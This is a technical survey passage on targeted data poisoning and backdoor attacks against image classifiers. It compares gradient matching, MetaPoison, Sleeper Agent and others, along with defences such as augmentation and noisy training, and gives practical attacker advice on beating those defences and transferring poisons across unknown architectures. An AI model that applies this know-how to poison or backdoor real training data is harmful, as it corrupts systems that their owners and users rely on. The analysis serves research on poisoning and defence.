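Random crops and flips can make a poison much less effective if the attacker ignored them when computing it. In one test, they cut the success rate of gradient matching from 100% to about a third, but the rate rose above 90% when the attacker included similar transformations when computing the poison. Changing the step size or batch size seems to weaken the poison less. A victim can also use stronger augmentation or noisy training steps as a defence. The settings that protect best also lower the model's accuracy, and attackers who know about them regain much of their success.

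### Why a small shift matters

In the CIFAR-10 tests of Geiping and colleagues, the victim mirrors each training image half the time. It also adds a blank border four pixels wide and crops a random square of the original size. The square can sit in 81 positions, so with mirroring each image has 162 versions. A poison appears exactly as the attacker made it once in 162 times on average, and about 78% of the poisons never appear in that form during the 40 epochs of training.

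Shifting an image moves the perturbation with it, so the pattern survives. But the network's response depends on where the pattern falls, because early layers compare neighbouring pixels and some layers skip positions to shrink the image. Suppose a network reduces a row of four pixels to the feature $3x_1-x_2+3x_3-x_4$, and the attacker wants to raise it by changing each pixel by at most 8. The table gives the change in the feature for two patterns.

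| Pattern | Original position | Mirrored | Shifted right by one pixel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+8,-8,+8,-8$ | 64 | −64 | −40 | −13.3 |
| $+8,+8,+8,+8$ | 32 | 32 | 8 | 24 |

An attacker who ignores augmentation picks the first pattern, which has the strongest possible effect in the original position, but mirroring the image reverses that effect. The second pattern is half as strong in the original position, but it raises the feature in all three versions, and its average effect is the highest the bound allows.

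### Passing gradients through the augmentation

Differentiable augmentation finds patterns of the second kind. The attacker minimizes the average loss over random transformations $T$,

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{B}_T(\Delta,\theta^*)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}_T$ is the gradient-matching loss computed on the transformed poisons $T_i(x_i+\Delta_i)$. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random shift, a crop and possibly a flip for each poison.
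2. Resample the result to the original size by bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest old ones.
3. Compute the loss on the resampled images and its gradient with respect to their pixels.
4. Pass this gradient back through the resampling to the original pixels and update them within the bound.

The fourth step is simple because resampling is linear. If a new pixel is 70% one old pixel and 30% its neighbour, the first receives 70% of the new pixel's gradient and the second 30%. If resampling multiplies the image by $M_T$, the gradient $g$ becomes $M_T^\top g$. Each update uses one random draw per poison, and the draws average out over many updates. The attacker needs no additional networks, so the amount of computation hardly changes.

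Geiping and colleagues tested the effect on ResNet-18 networks with a bound of 16, a budget of 1%, and their usual ten targets and eight victims per target.

| Surrogates | Differentiable augmentation | Victim augments | Success rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% (0) |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% (12.3) |
| 8 | no | no, as printed | 78.75% (11.8) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (6.1) |

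The victim's augmentation alone lowered the success rate by 67.5 percentage points, and the attacker recovered almost 59 of those points by preparing for it. Both differences are several times the standard errors, so ten targets are enough to show that the effect is large, but not to determine its exact size.

The row with eight surrogates probably mislabels its victims as training without augmentation. If the label is right, adding seven surrogates lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 78.75%. The caption also says that differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight, which makes sense only if both attacks faced victims that augmented. Fowl (2022), in *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, reprints the same four rates under the same caption. If the victims in this row did augment, using eight surrogates raised the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75%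 without preparing the poisons for crops and flips. Differentiable augmentation reached 91.25%, but the difference is smaller than its standard error, so the two methods may be equally good.

### Why MetaPoison's poisons held up

Huang and colleagues made their poisons without augmentation, but crops and flips weakened them only somewhat. They computed poisoned dog images for ten target bird images, using a six-layer network and one fixed set of training settings. They then trained 30 victims per target under each of several other settings, changing the step size, batch size or regularization, or adding augmentation. The poisons survived most changes well, though augmentation and large changes in step size or batch size reduced their success, but not substantially. The augmentation result surprised the researchers, who had thought it might cancel the poisons altogether.

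Several differences between the attacks could reconcile this with the drop to 32.5%. MetaPoison averages over 24 surrogate networks, so a pattern that depends on one network's exact response to exact pixels contributes little. If the misprint is what it seems, gradient matching gets the same benefit in the row with eight surrogates. MetaPoison also shifts every pixel of a given colour in the same way, wherever it is in the image, so cropping or mirroring leaves that part of the perturbation intact.

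The results are also closer than they first appear. MetaPoison's 42.5% success rate against Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18 victims, which used augmentation, is not far above the 32.5% for gradient matching without preparation at the same bound and budget. With only ten targets, that difference could be chance. Gradient matching's success rate fell further because it started at 100%. MetaPoison's success rate on the six-layer network was well below 100% even when surrogate and victim had the same settings.

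There is a simple reason why moderate changes in step size or batch size should matter little. With step size $\alpha$, batch size $B$ and training images whose gradients are $g_i$, one epoch moves the weights by roughly

$$-\frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i,$$

as long as the gradients do not change much during the epoch. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the push from the poisons, but it also doubles the push from the clean images, and the balance between them stays the same. Large changes invalidate the approximation, because longer or noisier steps take the network through different weights, where the gradients may no longer be aligned.

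### Longer training and poisons that arrive late

MetaPoison's poisons also worked when the victim trained well past the stages for which the attacker had optimized them. The attacker reinitialized the surrogates after about 24 epochs, but the victims trained for 200, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. The poisons remain in the data throughout, so they can still influence training after the surrogates' last epoch, but the experiment does not show when they had the most effect.

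The evidence on longer training is weaker for gradient matching. He et al. report a lower success rate than Geiping et al. and attribute it to their longer training schedule, but the two groups also chose targets and ran trials separately. A fair test would be to train victims on the same poisoned datasets for different lengths of time.

Poisons can also work when they are introduced after the victim is already well trained. Huang and colleagues trained a network on clean images for 100 epochs, computed poisons from its weights, and then fine-tuned it on all of CIFAR-10 with the poisons included. About 25 poisons among the 50,000 images were enough for a 100% success rate, even without the colour shift. However, the attacker knew the network's weights at the point when the poisons were introduced, so the experiment did not test the harder case in which an attacker has to guess both the weights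 and the timing.

### Augmentation as a defence

If ordinary crops and flips can disrupt a poison, stronger augmentation might stop one even when the attacker has prepared for them. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested this against gradient matching in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. They suspected that a targeted poison works by creating a small pocket in the decision boundary around the target, and that smoothing the boundary with augmentation would remove the pocket.

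Mixup blends images and their labels in the same proportions, which trains the network to change its predictions gradually between images. It also scales the perturbation by the poison's share of the blend, which averages a half with two images and a quarter with four. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. Cutout only blanks out part of the image. MaxUp makes several augmented versions of an image, in this case four cutouts, and trains on the one with the highest loss.

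The researchers trained ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 16 and a budget of 1%. All victims also used crops and flips. An unprepared attacker knew only about the crops and flips, while a prepared one trained the surrogate with the victim's stronger augmentation. The last two rows show gradient noise, which the researchers tested in the same experiment for comparison.

| Victim's training | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Accuracy on other images |
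|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Gradient noise, 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Gradient noise, 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

Only the weaker defences fit the title's claim of no trade-off. Mixup of two images, CutMix and cutout each lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but a prepared attacker still succeeded at least 60% of the time. The two augmentations that nearly stopped the unprepared attacker lowered accuracy by about five and six points. MaxUp was the only defence that kept a prepared attacker's success rate down to 20%.

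The prepared attack's results overstate how well CutMix protects, because an attacker who knows that the victim uses CutMix can still run the unprepared attack, which succeeded 75% of the time. The relevant figure for each defence is therefore the higher of its two attack success rates, and by that measure CutMix and two-image mixup are almost level. A stronger prepared attack is also conceivable. Borgnia and colleagues changed only how the surrogate trained, but an attacker could also mix images while computing the poisons and pass gradients through the mixing, as differentiable augmentation does for crops and flips.

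The paper describes these rates as averages over 20 runs, each with one new victim and one target. This cannot be right for every entry, because 20 such runs can produce only multiples of 5%, and the table includes rates such as 1% and 81.25%. With 20 runs, a drop from 90% to 75% could easily be chance. In tests by He and colleagues, mixup also weakened unprepared gradient matching, though by less. Cutout strengthened it, so cutout is a doubtful defence.

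The best augmentation also depends on the attack. Borgnia and colleagues planted a backdoor by putting a four-by-four-pixel patch on every training image of one class. CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36%, probably because it often cuts up or covers the patch, while mixup had no effect. An optimized perturbation covers the whole image, so the rectangle CutMix pastes in removes only part of it. CutMix also raised accuracy in the backdoor test by nine points, but the baseline was only 85% because the unprotected network had learned to recognize that class by its patch.

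### Noise on the gradients

The gradient noise in the table comes from differentially private training, which is designed to hide whether any particular example was in the training data. It limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum, so that no single example has much influence on the weights. In the simplest form of the guarantee, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\eta}$, where a smaller $\eta$ means more privacy, so changing $P$ examples can multiply it by at most $e^{P\eta}$.

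This guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. Suppose a clean network would give the target the attacker's label 1% of the time. To keep 500 poisons from raising this above 10%, $e^{500\eta}$ must be at most 10, so $\eta$ can be no more than about 0.0046. Image classifiers trained privately typically have an $\eta$ of 1 or more. *DP-InstaHide* proves that mixing $k$ images strengthens such guarantees at least $k$ times, but even with a fourfold gain, $\eta$ before mixing could be no more than about 0.018. If private training does stop 500 poisons in practice, it is more likely because the noise outweighs their small, coordinated effects on training than because the guarantee rules them out.

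Geiping and colleagues tested the noise without the full guarantee. To save computation, they limited the length of each batch's gradient rather than each example's, so a single poison could still dominate its batch. In their tests, reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. Borgnia and colleagues reduced the success rate to 1% with a loss of about ten points, but only against an attacker who had not prepared for the defense.

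An attacker can easily adapt to gradient noise. While matching the poisons' gradient to the target's, Geiping and colleagues added the same amount of noise to it as the defence does, drew new noise at every evaluation, and applied the same limit on the gradient's length. This trains the poisons to work despite the noise, much as differentiable augmentation trains them to work despite crops. In Borgnia and colleagues' test, a similar adaptation raised the success rate from 1% to 40% at the higher noise level. Fowl and Geiping's code library *data poisoning* includes a version of gradient matching adapted to this defence, so an attacker doesn't have to write one.

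### Training against poisons

The same library offers a defence based on adversarial training. The victim runs a poisoning attack against its own network during training, so that the network learns to classify correctly despite the poisons. The victim can use gradient matching or another attack, such as feature collision. Borgnia and colleagues did not include this defence in their comparison, so its effect and its loss of accuracy cannot be compared with those in the table. It needs more computation than mixup or CutMix, which only change the images before each training step, because the victim has to optimize poisons as well as weights. The victim also has to guess which attack to train against, because a network trained to resist gradient matching may still be vulnerable to poisons made with another objective.

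## Can several surrogates stand in for an unknown architecture?

An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture can compute one set of poisons on several surrogate networks at once. In tests from 2020 to 2022, this worked well when the victim's architecture was among the surrogates and less well when it was not. Adding more surrogates with the same architecture mainly helped against victims that also used it.

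### Putting the surrogates on one scale

With $m$ surrogates, the attacker minimizes the average attack loss across them, $\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_i(\Delta)$, within the perturbation bound. Each pixel update combines the gradients from all the networks, so the result is a single set of poisons.

Averaging the surrogates' losses is useful only if the losses have similar scales. Suppose the target's feature vector has length 100 in one surrogate and length 1 in another, and a poison misses it by a distance of 10 in the first and 1 in the second. The squared distances are 100 and 1, so the optimization would almost entirely reduce the loss on the first network, where the miss is already only 10% of the vector's length. Zhu and colleagues divide each squared distance by the squared length of the target's feature vector. The losses become 0.01 and 1, so the optimization mainly reduces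 the loss on the second network, where the miss is as large as the vector's length.

Gradient matching doesn't need this correction because its cosine loss ignores gradient length. MetaPoison averages raw differences between class scores across 24 surrogates. These share an architecture but are at different stages of training, and the better-trained ones probably have larger score differences and therefore more weight in the average.

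Even with equal scales, an average loss can hide a failure on some surrogates. Six surrogates with cosine losses of 0.47 have nearly the same average as four with 0.2 and two with 1. In the second case, the poisons push two of the networks in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, and the attack would probably fail on a victim like those two.

Each added surrogate also makes the optimization harder, as Zhu and colleagues point out for feature collision. The last feature layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 values, so a collision in six such networks has to match 3,072 feature values. A CIFAR-10 image has the same number of pixel values, and each can change only within the perturbation bound.

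### Copies of one design or a mixture of designs

Copies of one architecture with different random seeds tell the attacker how the poisons fare on average over seeds. They say nothing about other designs. To see the difference, take a fixed set of poisons and let the attacker's loss vary between architectures with variance $\sigma_{\text{arch}}^2$, and between seeds of the same architecture with variance $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$. Suppose the attacker draws $A$ architectures at random from those a victim might use, and trains $m/A$ copies of each. The average loss over these $m$ surrogates then differs from the true average over victims by a mean squared error of

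$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{arch}}^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{m}.$$

Six copies of one architecture give a variance of $\sigma_{\text{arch}}^2+\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/6$, while two copies of each of three architectures give $\sigma_{\text{arch}}^2/3+\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/6$. Adding copies of the same architectures shrinks only the second term. The formula is a rough guide, since attackers don't choose architectures at random and they optimize the poisons on the same surrogates they use to measure the loss.

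Using several surrogates with the victim's architecture works better than using one, though sometimes only slightly. In Souri and colleagues' tests of the Sleeper Agent backdoor, four ResNet-18s trained on clean data did clearly better than one, but using two instead of one added only two points, whether or not the surrogates were retrained on the poisons.

### When the victim's architecture is in the ensemble

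Geiping and colleagues directly compared copies with a mixture. They used gradient matching with a bound of 8 and a budget of 1% on the 100 CIFAR-10 trials that Schwarzschild and colleagues set up for victims trained from scratch. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55 | 37 | 7 |
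| Two ResNet-18s, two MobileNetV2s and two VGG11s | 49 | 38 | 35 |

Adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates made no difference on the other two architectures. Even the ten-point gain on ResNet-18 victims could be chance, since its standard error is about seven points. The mixed ensemble raised the success rate on VGG11 by 27 points, roughly five standard errors. It contained six networks instead of four, but size alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because going from one network to four had no effect on VGG11.

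The mixed ensemble contained every architecture the researchers attacked, so its result on VGG11 shows that one set of poisons can work on three known architectures at once, but is not evidence about unknown ones. The attack also went beyond the benchmark's rules, which give the attacker a ResNet-18 and treat the other two architectures as unknown.

Including an architecture did not always help. Two MobileNetV2s in the ensemble raised the success rate on MobileNetV2 victims by only one or two points, well within the error. Poisons made on a ResNet-18 may already work about as well on MobileNetV2 as the attack allows at this bound. However, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list a 25% success rate for gradient matching on MobileNetV2 on the benchmark's results page, while Geiping and colleagues measured 36%. The two groups agree on the other victims, at 45% and 8%.

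VGG11's resistance also depends on the bound. In He and colleagues' tests with a bound of 16, gradient matching with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded on 43% of VGG11 victims. They used different victims and targets, but the gap is so large that the bound probably explains much of it. An attacker who can make larger changes may have less need for a mixed ensemble.

### Ensembles in the benchmark's transfer-learning test

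Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested two older attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope, with ensembles of surrogates. Each victim had a frozen feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and a new last layer trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The benchmark's black-box victims were again a VGG11 and a MobileNetV2. The perturbation bound was 8, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

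| Attack and number of poisons | White-box, one surrogate | White-box, ensemble | Black-box, one surrogate | Black-box, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 50 | 23 | 17 | 7 | 19.5 |
| Feature collision, 100 | 59 | 40 | 5 | 33 |
| Feature collision, 250 | 93 | 79 | 17 | 69 |
| Convex Polytope, 50 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 22 |
| Convex Polytope, 100 | 38 | 33 | 2.5 | 28 |
| Convex Polytope, 250 | 49 | 47 | 5 | 37 |

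The ensemble mattered more than the objective in the black-box test. With 100 poisons, the ensemble added 28 points to feature collision and about 26 to Convex Polytope, while the two attacks differed by at most five points. With 250 poisons, it added 52 and 32 points. Convex Polytope did far worse than feature collision at this largest budget, although Zhu and colleagues had designed it to transfer better. One plausible reason is that 250 poisons can surround a target so easily that the loss reaches zero before most of them have changed much.

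In the white-box test, feature collision lost 14 to 19 points at the two larger budgets when it had to work on several networks. Convex Polytope lost five points or fewer, which fits the argument that it constrains each poison less.

It is doubtful that the ensemble attacks were really "black-box". Schwarzschild and colleagues write that the attacker used several architectures but don't name them. The only CIFAR-100 networks they list are ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11, so the ensemble probably included at least one of the two victims' architectures. It may even have included the victims' own feature extractors. The results with 50 poisons give this suspicion some support, because the ensemble attacks did as well on the supposedly unknown networks as on the known one. If the architectures did overlap, the table supports the same conclusion as the gradient-matching test, that attackers gain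 a great deal from including the victim's architecture among their surrogates.

The largest budget, 250 poisons, is also unrealistic. All the poisons come from one class, and the fine-tuning set has 250 images per class, so the attacker has altered every image in that class. The reported standard errors imply 200 black-box trials at the two smaller budgets, but only 100 for three of the four black-box results at 250 poisons, so those three results may cover just one of the two victims.

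### When the victim's architecture is left out

Souri and colleagues tested an unknown design more directly with their Sleeper Agent attack. They trained victims from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 16 and a poison budget of 1%. For each of three victim architectures, they computed poisons on four networks of the other two architectures, and then on six networks that included the victim's architecture. They measured success as the share of images carrying the trigger that the victim labeled as the attacker wanted.

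| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, retrained four times | 85% | 29% | 32% |
| MobileNetV2 and ResNet-34, four networks | 70% | not tested | 46% |
| The two architectures other than the victim's, four networks | 63% | 42% | 55% |
| All three architectures, six networks | 68% | 67% | 85% |

Leaving the victim's architecture out of the ensemble lowered the success rate by 25 points on MobileNetV2 and by 30 on VGG11. Standard errors elsewhere in the paper are mostly four to six points, so either drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving it out also made the ensemble smaller, but that explains at most part of the difference. On ResNet-18, the rate fell by only five points, to 63%, the same rate as with a single clean-trained ResNet-18 surrogate. The other two architectures were therefore an adequate substitute for that victim.

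Mixed ensembles without the victim's architecture still did better than a single ResNet-18, by 23 points on VGG11 and by a less certain 13 points on MobileNetV2. The ensembles used no retraining, whereas the single surrogate went through four rounds of it. Retraining had helped greatly against other ResNet-18s, but the resulting poisons still failed on about 70% of the triggered images when the victim had another architecture. Souri and colleagues give no result for a single surrogate without retraining on these victims, so the effect of retraining across architectures is unclear. Their comparison also leaves out a mixed ensemble with retraining, which might be the strongest option.

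In these tests, some "unknown" architectures were more like the surrogates than others. The second ensemble in the table contained no ResNet-18, but it contained ResNet-34s, which use more of the same kind of blocks. Its 70% on ResNet-18 is the highest rate in the table for an architecture outside the ensemble. An unusual design can be much harder to attack, as GoogLeNet was for the two polytope attacks.

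All the victims so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine. An ensemble of ResNets, VGGs and MobileNets contains no transformer, so its success on an unfamiliar convolutional network is weak evidence that it would succeed on a transformer. Gradient matching with a ResNet-18 surrogate had a 36% success rate on a vision transformer in a test by He and colleagues, but that victim had started from pre-trained weights, so the result does not settle whether poisons made on convolutional networks work on transformers.

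### Some architectures make better surrogates

Huang and colleagues tested whether MetaPoison's poisons transfer between a six-layer convolutional network, a ResNet20 and a VGG13. They computed poisoned dog images on each architecture, then trained victims of all three from scratch with a 1% poison budget and no data augmentation. MetaPoison always uses many surrogates, but in this test the surrogates for each set of poisons all had the same architecture. Each row of the table gives the architecture used to compute the poisons.

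| Surrogates | Six-layer victim | ResNet20 victim | VGG13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

MetaPoison's poisons, crafted using only ResNet20s, succeeded at least 72% of the time on every architecture tested, whereas gradient matching with four copies of a ResNet-18 reached only 7% on VGG11. MetaPoison staggers its surrogates and restarts them repeatedly, so they vary more than four finished networks. Its poisons also include a colour shift, and Huang and colleagues trained their victim networks without image augmentation. Any of these differences could have made the poisons transfer better, and no experiment separates them.

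The table also shows that the victim's own architecture is not always the best surrogate. Poisons made on the six-layer network succeeded against VGG13 victims 87% of the time, while those made on VGG13s succeeded only 49% of the time. VGG13 was thus easy to poison but a poor surrogate. Demontis and colleagues had already found that, for small classifiers, poisons made on a smoother surrogate sometimes did more damage than those made on the victim's own model.

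Huang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Their VGG13 lacked batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals by their mean and spread over the current batch and may keep the poisons from fitting the surrogate too closely. They advise attackers to use the strongest architecture available, which was ResNet20 in their test.

ResNets don't always make better surrogates than VGGs. In Souri and colleagues' results, Sleeper Agent poisons made on a VGG11 succeeded 57% of the time on ResNet-18 victims, while poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded only 32% of the time on VGG11. MetaPoison's results showed the opposite pattern, with ResNet20 poisons doing much better on VGG13 than VGG13 poisons did on ResNet20. The attacks and the exact networks differ, so an attacker can't safely assume that a ranking of surrogates for one method holds for another. A mixed ensemble avoids the need to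 pick one.

### Two tests on a commercial service

In 2020, both groups tried their poisons on Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trained an image classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing the architecture or the training settings. Neither group used a mixed ensemble.

Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 to Google's service with the poisoned dogs they had made on ResNet20s. They trained 20 classifiers, two for each of ten target birds, for one node-hour each. With budgets as low as 0.5%, the classifiers labeled the target birds as dogs more than 15% of the time, or about four times in 20, and their accuracy on other images hardly suffered. The poisons clearly had some effect on a system the attackers knew nothing about, but they were much less reliable than on the six-layer network or the VGG13. The service hid its architecture, augmentation and schedule, so nobody outside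 Google could tell which of them weakened the attack.

Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on ImageNet. They wanted one picture of an otter to be classified as a Labrador retriever, and computed the poisons on a ResNet-18 with a bound of 32, four times the usual strict limit. The service accepted at most a million images, so they uploaded up to 950 from each class. They trained the classifier five times, with ten node-hours per run, and it reached 69% accuracy each time. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most likely labels for the otter in every run, but was the top label in only one.

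That is one success in five by the definition used for the other attacks, for a single target and with large changes to the images. The 0.1% budget was also large, about the size of a whole ImageNet class, and all the poisons were Labradors. The top-five result is more consistent and suggests that the poisons moved the classifier in the intended direction each time. These five runs are the only evidence in *Witches' Brew* on an unknown architecture at ImageNet scale, because all its other ImageNet victims had the same architecture as the surrogate.

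### What the extra networks cost

The amount of compute an ensemble needs depends heavily on the attack. Geiping and colleagues calculate that each of MetaPoison's 24 surrogates takes as much compute as 360 epochs of ordinary training, not including its pre-training.

Most of the computation in gradient matching goes into training the surrogates. Training six networks for 40 epochs each, as the researchers trained their victim networks, takes 240 epochs. The optimization processes only the poisons. With 500 poisons, 250 steps and eight restarts, it processes a million images per surrogate, equivalent to 20 epochs, or 120 epochs for all six. These passes are slower than ordinary ones because the attacker has to differentiate a gradient. Even if they took three times as long, the whole attack would take the equivalent of about 600 epochs, less than two of MetaPoison's 24 surrogates require.

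If the attacker knows the architecture, retraining one surrogate is a better use of training runs than adding copies of it. In Souri and colleagues' tests, one surrogate retrained four times took five training runs and did better than four clean-trained copies, which took four. Combining the two methods takes 20 runs and added only three points. If the architecture is unknown, the results for gradient matching and Sleeper Agent favour training surrogates with different architectures instead.

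On ImageNet, the computation needed to train surrogates is less of an obstacle for an ensemble of different architectures than for one made of copies of a single architecture. Public libraries usually offer only one or two sets of trained weights for each architecture, but they cover many architectures, including all those that Geiping and colleagues attacked. Computing poisons takes just under four hours of graphics card time per network, so using six networks would take roughly a day.

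## What happened when attacks were tested under the same conditions?

Most of the success rates so far come from the people who designed the attacks, and each group chose its own networks, perturbation bound and training schedule. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested six attacks under the same conditions. Most did far worse than their original papers suggested, though often for reasons unrelated to transfer, such as a tighter bound. Bullseye Polytope gives the clearest measure of transfer, because it succeeded 85% of the time against the network the attacker had used to compute the poisons and 8.5% of the time against two other networks.

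### Four attacks in roughly their original settings

Before setting common rules, the researchers re-created four attacks in settings close to the originals. Feature collision and Convex Polytope each target a single image. The other two are backdoor attacks that use a small patch as the trigger.

The clean-label backdoor starts with a correctly labelled base image $b$ and makes it harder for a surrogate to classify:

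$$\hat x=b+\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(b+\delta,\theta),\,y\big).$$

The attacker then adds the patch. Because the rest of the image no longer predicts the label well, the victim model tends to learn the patch instead. The hidden-trigger backdoor, like feature collision, alters a base image until its features match those of another image. In this attack the other image carries the patch, so the patch isn't visible in the poisons.

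| Attack | Poisons | Bound | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 in 50,000 | none | AlexNet variant, all layers fine-tuned | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | 5 in 500 | 25.5 | ResNet-18, last layer retrained | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 in 50,000 | 16 | narrow ResNet, trained from scratch | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 in 50,000 | 16 | AlexNet variant, last layer retrained | 69% |

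Few developers still use AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each of 100 trials, the researchers drew a random target, random base images and one of ten trained copies of the network. A success rate $p$ therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, or at most five percentage points.

Some of these settings were easier for the attacker than those in the original papers. Shafahi and colleagues had reached at most 60% success with feature collision when all of the victim's layers could change. In these tests, the victims fine-tuned with a very small step size, about 0.00016, so their features may have stayed close to the ones the attacker used. Zhu and colleagues designed Convex Polytope for victims with unknown weights, but here the attacker had the victim's own feature extractor.

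Only the clean-label backdoor had to transfer to a different network. Its surrogate was a ResNet-18 trained to resist small changes to its input, and the victim was a narrower ResNet with random initial weights. The other three high rates therefore came from white-box attacks.

### Changing one condition at a time

The researchers then varied these settings. The table gives success rates in per cent. An asterisk marks a condition that the re-created setting already met, and a dash means there was no test.

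| Condition | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created setting | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation, Adam optimizer | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Augmentation, gradient descent with momentum | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88* | 80 | 18 |
| Bound of 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
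| Victim of another architecture | 4 | 16 | 86* | 2 |
| Mirrored target | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Convex Polytope fell from 88% to 16% because its poisons, computed on a ResNet-18, mostly failed to transfer to the victim's MobileNetV2. Feature collision's fall to 4% is harder to interpret. Its black-box victim was a ResNet-18, and it also scored 4% in the separate test of ResNet-18 victims. The paper doesn't specify the surrogate in that separate test, but it was probably also a ResNet-18, because the hidden-trigger backdoor did better there (18%) than in the black-box test (2%). If so, feature collision failed on ResNet-18s even when the attacker knew the network, and switching to an unknown network could hardly have lowered its success rate further.

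Tightening the bound and mirroring the target don't change what the attacker knows about the network, so the resulting drops in success don't measure transfer between networks. Feature collision originally penalized larger changes to an image but set no limit on them, and one of its poisoned cats was unrecognizable. A bound of 8 prevented such changes. Mirroring the target tests whether the attack works when the attacker doesn't have the exact picture. The networks in this test had trained without mirrored images, so the flip may have affected them more than it would a normally trained network.

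The augmentation rows combine several changes. For feature collision and Convex Polytope, the researchers added crops and flips to the pre-training, and feature collision's network also gained input normalization, which puts the colour channels on a common scale. The attacker seems to have computed the poisons on these improved networks. If so, the lower rates suggest that better-trained extractors are harder to poison, which is a separate problem from crops and flips displacing a finished poison. Augmentation raised the ResNet-18s' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 95%.

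Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that networks trained by gradient descent with momentum are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The results for Convex Polytope fit that conclusion, but feature collision did nine points better without Adam, with a standard error of about seven.

The clean-label backdoor had a different problem. Its victim trained from scratch and augmented the poisoned images, and success fell from 86% to 1%. Random crops can remove a three-by-three-pixel patch from the corner of an image, and mirroring moves it to the other side, so the victim's training probably did make the poison ineffective. The same backdoor transferred well to a different architecture, with 80% success on ResNet-18 victims.

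The success of both backdoors also depended on the patch. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a patch three pixels wide and 69% with one eight pixels wide. When the researchers gave the clean-label backdoor the other attack's patch, shrunk to three pixels wide, its success rate dropped from 86% to 2%.

### Did new pre-training data make the attacks harder?

In the re-created settings, when victims reused a network, they fine-tuned it on images already used to pre-train it. Developers normally reuse a network because they have a new task and little data for it, so the researchers switched to ResNet-18 extractors pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The attacker still knew the extractor. Convex Polytope's success rate rose to 100%, while feature collision's fell to 16% and the hidden-trigger backdoor's to 25%. The researchers conclude in the published paper that realistic transfer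 learning may be less vulnerable than the original tests implied.

But this test also switched the victims of feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor from AlexNet variants to ResNet-18s. Using ResNet-18 victims had already reduced the attacks' success rates to 4% and 18%. New pre-training data raised those rates by 12 and 7 points, although the smaller gain could be chance. In a June 2020 draft, Schwarzschild and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same numbers, that these attacks work better when the two datasets are separate. The comparison with ResNet-18 victims supports the draft. Only the clean-label backdoor clearly became less successful, and its designers had meant it for victims trained from scratch.

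### Why a percentage budget does not fix the difficulty

The researchers next enlarged the training set from 500 images to all 50,000, keeping the share of poisons at 1%. They kept the rest of each attack's re-created setting the same. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard errors mostly between five and seven percentage points.

| Poisons and training images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
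|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 500 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 25 in 2,500 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 100 in 10,000 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 300 in 30,000 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 500 in 50,000 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

On the smallest training set, Convex Polytope succeeded almost every time and the clean-label backdoor had little or no success, but on the full dataset the backdoor did better. A victim network trained from scratch probably needs many patched images before it learns the patch at all. A larger training set also contains more clean images that resemble Convex Polytope's target, and Aghakhani and colleagues found that such neighbours often keep a target in its own class.

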